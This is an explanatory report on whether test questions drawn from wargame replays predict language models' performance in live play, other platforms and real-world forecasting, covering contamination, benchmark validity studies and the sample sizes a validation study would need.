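A model trained on public replays may have seen the answers, because a replay records where the hidden tank was and who won. The model probably won't remember a single match stored as five megabytes of numbers. It could more easily learn where players tend to hide on a map, and copies of the finished questions would be easier still to memorise. Using recent matches reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a new match may use an old scenario.

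Keeping the replays private protects the answers but, as with private questions, prevents outside checks, including searches for exploits. It also gives the archive's owner an advantage. If Yin and colleagues train their planned wargame agents on the archive, those agents will have a head start on any questions drawn from it.

Each match in *Age of LLM* starts on a new random map, so models have no fixed opening position to memorise. Ricci has made the replays and a program for viewing them public. The engine (the software that runs the game) is private, but researchers may ask for access. Outsiders can therefore use the replays to recount the results, but they need Ricci's permission to run a match or inspect the code that applies the rules.

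This arrangement suits live play, because the next match will differ from the published ones. A replay-based test would need almost the reverse, with a public engine and private replays. The test-maker could let an independent organisation run the private questions on any model, and publish each batch of questions and replays after retiring it. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and checking whether models have already seen the source material.

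Ricci paid between $0.10 and $1.91 per match, depending on the model, and could afford only 54 matches. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but seven matches are too few to rule out a true win rate as low as 59 percent.

### One platform or several?

Using a single platform has advantages. Every model faces the same rules, so differences between models can't come from differences between simulators. The evaluation needs only one rule sheet and one set of symbols. Scores from different years are easier to compare, as long as the rules don't change.

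Using a single platform also takes much less work. Goecks and colleagues wanted a simulator that programs could control, that ran faster than real time and in many copies at once, and that modelled combat realistically. They found none that met all their requirements without changes, so they adapted both StarCraft II and OpSim, a military planning tool, and built the same attack in each.

Results from StarCraft II and OpSim show how hard it is to change only the platform. In StarCraft II, the learning program received images of the map and earned points for crossing a dry valley. It did slightly better than a human who played ten battles. In OpSim, it received 17 numbers for each unit and earned points on a different scale. It lost 0.4 units per battle on average, compared with about 4 for a program that followed military doctrine. The learning program did well on both platforms, but the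 information it received, the scoring and the player it was compared with all differed, so the results are weak evidence of the platform's own effect.

Two obvious candidates for a second platform are Mozi and *Command: Modern Air Naval Operations*. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, describe Mozi as a Chinese system that covers several domains of warfare, from whole campaigns to small engagements. *Command* is a commercial game that the US and many NATO partners use. Mozi is also a platform for training AI agents, and its developers meant it to imitate *Command*. The two may therefore share assumptions, so agreement between them would be weak evidence.

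Either would be a more independent check on MiaoSuan. But if a model did well with tanks on MiaoSuan and badly with ships on *Command*, the cause could be the change of platform or the change from tanks to ships. To tell which, the test-maker would need a land battle that both platforms can represent.

RAND researchers gave similar advice about military models long before language models. Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996), in *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, recommended developing a set of models with different capabilities instead of one "supermodel". Davis and Blumenthal wanted designers to build models that others could compare directly. Later, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, complained that discussions of how to model combat had not converged and were too often about labels. This disagreement strengthens the case for a second platform, since one would be enough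 if experts agreed on how combat works.

The test-maker could rebuild 50 MiaoSuan positions on a second platform and play out the options there, without needing a second archive of 400,000 matches. If the best option differed in 15 of them, about 30 percent of the answer key would depend on the platform, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Trying several combat tables on MiaoSuan itself would take even less work. This would reveal answers that depend on the designers' numbers, but not those that depend on the platform's maps or its players' habits.

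## Do scores on such tests predict performance anywhere else?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare models' scores on questions from wargame replays with their results in live play, their results on another platform, or experts' ratings of their plans. Rebuilding MiaoSuan positions on a second platform would test the answer key, but it wouldn't show whether a model that answers well also plays well.

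The WGSR-Bench results can't show whether test scores predict performance elsewhere, because Yin and colleagues gave the three parts to different models. The only overlap with live play is the company Zhipu. Its GLM-4V scored 27.0 on the situational awareness questions, and a Zhipu model won 41 percent of its live games. These may not be the same model, and a correlation needs many models anyway.

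The nearest evidence comes from other benchmarks, other games and one real war.

### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Without measuring performance on the real task, researchers can't establish how well a test predicts it (the test's veridicality), but they can compare the test with other tests. Evidence is convergent when tests of the same ability rank models similarly, and discriminant when tests of different abilities rank them differently. A test needs both kinds, because a test that ranks models the same way as every other test doesn't measure a specific ability.

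In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of evidence in 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what the makers said each one measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They excluded four benchmarks on which the leading models barely differed from the middling ones, and four whose results depended too much on answer format. Then they compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

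Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed, but so did benchmarks of different capabilities. The reasoning benchmarks agreed with the knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they were meant to measure the same thing, though a concept such as bias may cover several different things.

Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which individual questions a model would get right. For each pair of benchmarks, they first gave the model one ability score for both, then a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. These results don't suggest that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. The method can detect a difference where one exists, since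 the improvement was 0.062 when benchmarks of refusing harmful requests were paired with benchmarks of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

If models' scores on WGSR-Bench correlated with their scores on a StarCraft test, that would be weak evidence that both measure strategic reasoning, because both might correlate just as strongly with scores on a general knowledge quiz. WGSR-Bench also needs discriminant evidence that its three parts measure different skills, and researchers can't look for it until the same models take all three parts.

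Answer format can also make tests look alike. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When they classified formats only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. WGSR-Bench uses an AI judge for its policy part and multiple choice for the other two, so a model could do well on the policy part and badly on the others, or the reverse, because of the format.

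Since 1959, psychologists have had a way to check whether tests measure separate abilities, which is to measure every ability by every method. A test-maker could write the opponent questions and the policy questions in both formats. If scores on the two versions of the opponent test correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on policy tests in the same format, reading an opponent is probably a separate skill.

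A benchmark sometimes measures something other than its stated subject. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy scores agree better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reading, just as a model in a wargame can send the squad into the village because it misread the map.

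Desai and colleagues included only single-exchange tasks, so their study has no live games. They have published their data and suggest that developers of a new benchmark run it on some of the same models. The owners of WGSR-Bench could do this fairly cheaply without releasing the questions.

### The problem of general ability

Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for some models being better at nearly everything. That adjustment matters for any study of replay questions. Suppose question scores and live-play results each correlate at 0.8 with general ability and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A researcher might conclude from this that the wargame questions predicted wargame play, when any hard exam would have predicted it equally well. If the correlation between question scores and live-play results were 0.80, the correlation after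 controlling for general ability would be (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.44.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers a more elaborate way to separate abilities. Psychologists use factor analysis to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores. When researchers apply it to language models, the main factor mostly reflects the model's size. Kearns therefore includes size in the analysis, which assumes that size influences a model's abilities and that these influence its scores, with some measurement error.

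This method removed the dominant factor from a public leaderboard's results, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on how performance grows with model size. But it requires each model's size, which the leading American companies don't publish. It also requires results from many tests, and there is only one benchmark for wargame replays. Adjusting for the same models' scores on a test of general ability would be cruder but more practical.

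### A small change of setting

Even a minor change in how people use a model can alter its scores. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to models through the programming interface (API) and the ordinary chatbot website. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, running each question five times. They put each question into a fresh chat with personalisation turned off, and submitted it to the API and the chatbot within seconds of each other.

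Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, with a margin of error of about two points. The gap varied, which affected comparisons between models. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API, 92.4 to 87.3. On the website, Haiku was slightly ahead, 89.0 to 88.3.

The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a general knowledge test where every system scored between about 92 and 96 percent, and 0.96 on a harder test where scores ran from about 12 to 63 percent. Seven systems are too few to make any one of these figures precise, but random error would produce this pattern. Suppose each score has a typical error of 2 points in both settings. If the systems' true scores typically differ from their average by 1 point, the correlation will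 be about 0.2 even if those true scores are the same in both settings. If they typically differ from their average by 15 points, it will be about 0.98.

A validation study therefore needs models of widely varying strength. That range makes the problem of general ability worse, because a very weak model will do badly on both the questions and the games.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API by adding leaked or published versions of the companies' hidden instructions. This reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore which setting did better. The cause may be something outsiders can't see, or the companies may run slightly different versions of a model in the two settings.

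This study kept the wording of its questions the same throughout. Moving from a written question to a command post changes the task, the information, the time available and the stakes, so there is little reason to assume that rankings would stay the same. The study can't show how much they would change.

### Does skill in one game carry over to another?

The best evidence that scores on such tests might predict performance in other games comes from *GENSTRAT*, which had 12 models play over 40,000 matches in 50 computer-generated card games with betting. The resulting ranking predicted how the models did in new games of the same kind. It also predicted how they did in six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and it was a better predictor than a ranking of general ability.

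A replay-based test needs this kind of result. But here performance in some games predicted performance in other games built with the same software, and none of the tests used written questions about somebody else's match. The models also received the rules and a list of legal moves each turn, and such a list would be hard to provide for a wargame with thousands of possible actions.

Even within the card games, some models were better suited to some games than to others. These differences produced about a third as much variance as differences in overall strength, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.75 between models' true strengths in any two of the games. Without Llama 3.3 70B, which lost heavily, the estimated correlation falls to about 0.6 and becomes very uncertain. Two games on different wargame platforms would probably have less in common than two card games from one generator.

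Rankings also depend on the choice of score. *GENSTRAT* ranked models by chips won and by matches won, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.77, even though they came from the same matches. There is little reason to expect scores on replay questions to correlate much more strongly than that with live play.

Other studies train a model on one game and test whether it improves at others. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), training on Tetris and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, also helped with other games, planning puzzles and a simulated shopping task. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* that for some conversational games, training on other games helped more than training on the game itself. Games about exploring a space transferred best, which is mildly encouraging for wargames.

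*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reported much less success with fast action games. A small model trained on obstacle courses and dodging, but not shooting, scored zero in a shooting game. Adding obstacle-course training also made models worse at a survival game, because they kept running forward and fell.

However, training studies and correlation studies measure different things. Stronger models may be better at both chess and wargames even if practising chess doesn't improve a model's wargaming. A replay-based test can be useful for prediction as long as the correlation holds, though evidence from training would help to explain the correlation.

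The language of a game can also affect how well models play. *Skill Issue* (2026) gave three small models the same abstract games in several languages. They generally played best in English, and Hebrew was among their worst languages. The gap between languages was largest in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields. A ranking from a Chinese-language test might therefore not hold for an English-speaking headquarters, even if the positions were identical.

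*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) cites evidence from BALROG, an earlier collection of games, of a gap between what models know and what they do. A model might correctly answer a question about why the drone should fly first, then fail to launch it during a match.

### Questions about a war in progress

For more realism, a test can use real events instead of games. WARBENCH uses past conflicts, but a model's training data may include how those ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoids this problem by using the early 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, which began after the models were trained.

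The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran was likely to retaliate militarily. For each moment, they gave five models news articles published before it and asked for an analysis and a probability. They collected 158 articles for the first moment and 1,787 for the last, and left in the repetition and contradictions that a real analyst would face.

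The score for each question was 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event had occurred by the cutoff and 0 if it hadn't. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects such as gas prices (0.79) and worst on the spread of the war and on political signals (0.67 each).

Li and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank models, partly because some models give bolder probabilities than others. The scoring rule rewards that boldness. On events with a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who honestly answers 70 percent will average 0.58, while one who always answers 100 percent will average 0.70. If 30 of the 42 events happened, always answering 100 percent would score 0.71, almost the same as the models' scores. GPT-5.4's score of 0.63, the lowest of the five, may partly reflect caution. Squaring the distance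 between forecast and outcome would fix this, because honest probabilities would then score best on average.

Another difficulty is that the war was still going on. Li and colleagues gave each event at least a week to happen and otherwise counted it as not having happened. They admit that a different cutoff could change which events count. They also chose the moments afterwards, with help from five people in the region who named the ones they remembered most vividly. The models had no hindsight, but the researchers used it to choose the moments, as a test-maker would when picking the decisive moment of a replay.

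Some later information may have reached the models as well. In an answer quoted for 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. Perhaps early reports named him, or a news site updated an article after publishing it. Saving copies of articles as they appear would keep such updates from reaching the models.

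This approach draws on a real war, with stakes and confusion that no archive of matches can supply. But all 42 questions come from that one war, so it has the same weakness as a test built on a single platform. The questions also cover only what will happen, not what to do, and history can't be restarted to try another option. A model trained after March 2026 may already know the answers. The study therefore complements replay questions about an opponent's next move, and it would be useful to know whether the same models do well at both.

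### How to test the claim

A direct test would put the same models through four tasks:

1. Answer questions from MiaoSuan replays.
2. Play whole matches on MiaoSuan against a fixed set of opponents.
3. Play land battles on a second platform from different designers.
4. Write plans for new situations, which experienced officers rate without knowing who wrote them.

The models would also take a general ability test and a short quiz on each platform's rules. The live matches should use different scenarios from the questions, or familiarity with one map could help with both. Each model should play both sides of every scenario. Officers should also rate some plans by other officers. Every plan should have a length limit so that thoroughness on paper doesn't decide the result.

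Every model should have the same supporting software in live play. In *lmgame-Bench*, 86.7 percent of runs with such software beat random moves, compared with 60 percent of runs without it. The team should also publish its predictions in advance and keep one set of scenarios for a single final test. *Legal Is Not Good* follows both practices, and its referee counts illegal moves instead of letting the model try again.

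| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Questions don't predict live play on MiaoSuan | The claim fails even for the game the questions came from |
| Questions predict play on MiaoSuan only | The test measures skill at MiaoSuan |
| Questions predict everything, but no better than the general ability test | The wargame questions add nothing |
| Questions predict the officers' ratings but not play | The test may reward good writing or textbook knowledge |
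| Questions predict play on both platforms and the ratings, beyond general ability | The claim to measure wider strategic skill has real support |

The last result would be far stronger evidence than a wargame's resemblance to real operations, although a highly rated plan may not lead to a well-run operation.

The study would need many models. Suppose the correlation *r* between question scores and live play is 0.6. The usual way to calculate a 95 percent interval is to convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and convert both results back to correlations.

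| Models | 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With only ten models, the result would be consistent with both a nearly perfect test and a useless one. Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other, so 40 models from eight companies provide less information than 40 unrelated models would. To account for this, Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, treated each family as a single unit when they calculated uncertainty.

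Each model also has to play enough matches. If true win rates typically vary by 15 points around an average of 50 percent, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.56 with ten matches per model and about 0.76 with a hundred. Testing 40 models on two platforms with a hundred matches each would take 8,000 matches, which is impractical for long games. *CivBench* (2026), which uses the strategy game Civilization VI, includes at most eight games per model. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. Short scenarios would be more practical but would test less long-range planning.

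It would be quicker to compare the WGSR-Bench volunteers' scores with their own MiaoSuan results. If all 150 had match records, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.69. That would be good evidence that the questions predict match results for human players. Models might still get the same questions right for different reasons, such as having read more about tanks.

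A pilot could start with the public replays of *Age of LLM*, which record the board, each player's view and every action. Researchers could turn these replays into questions, give them to the 15 models that played, and compare each model's score with its match results. The models averaged only about seven matches, so the pilot would need more live matches, which require Ricci's permission.
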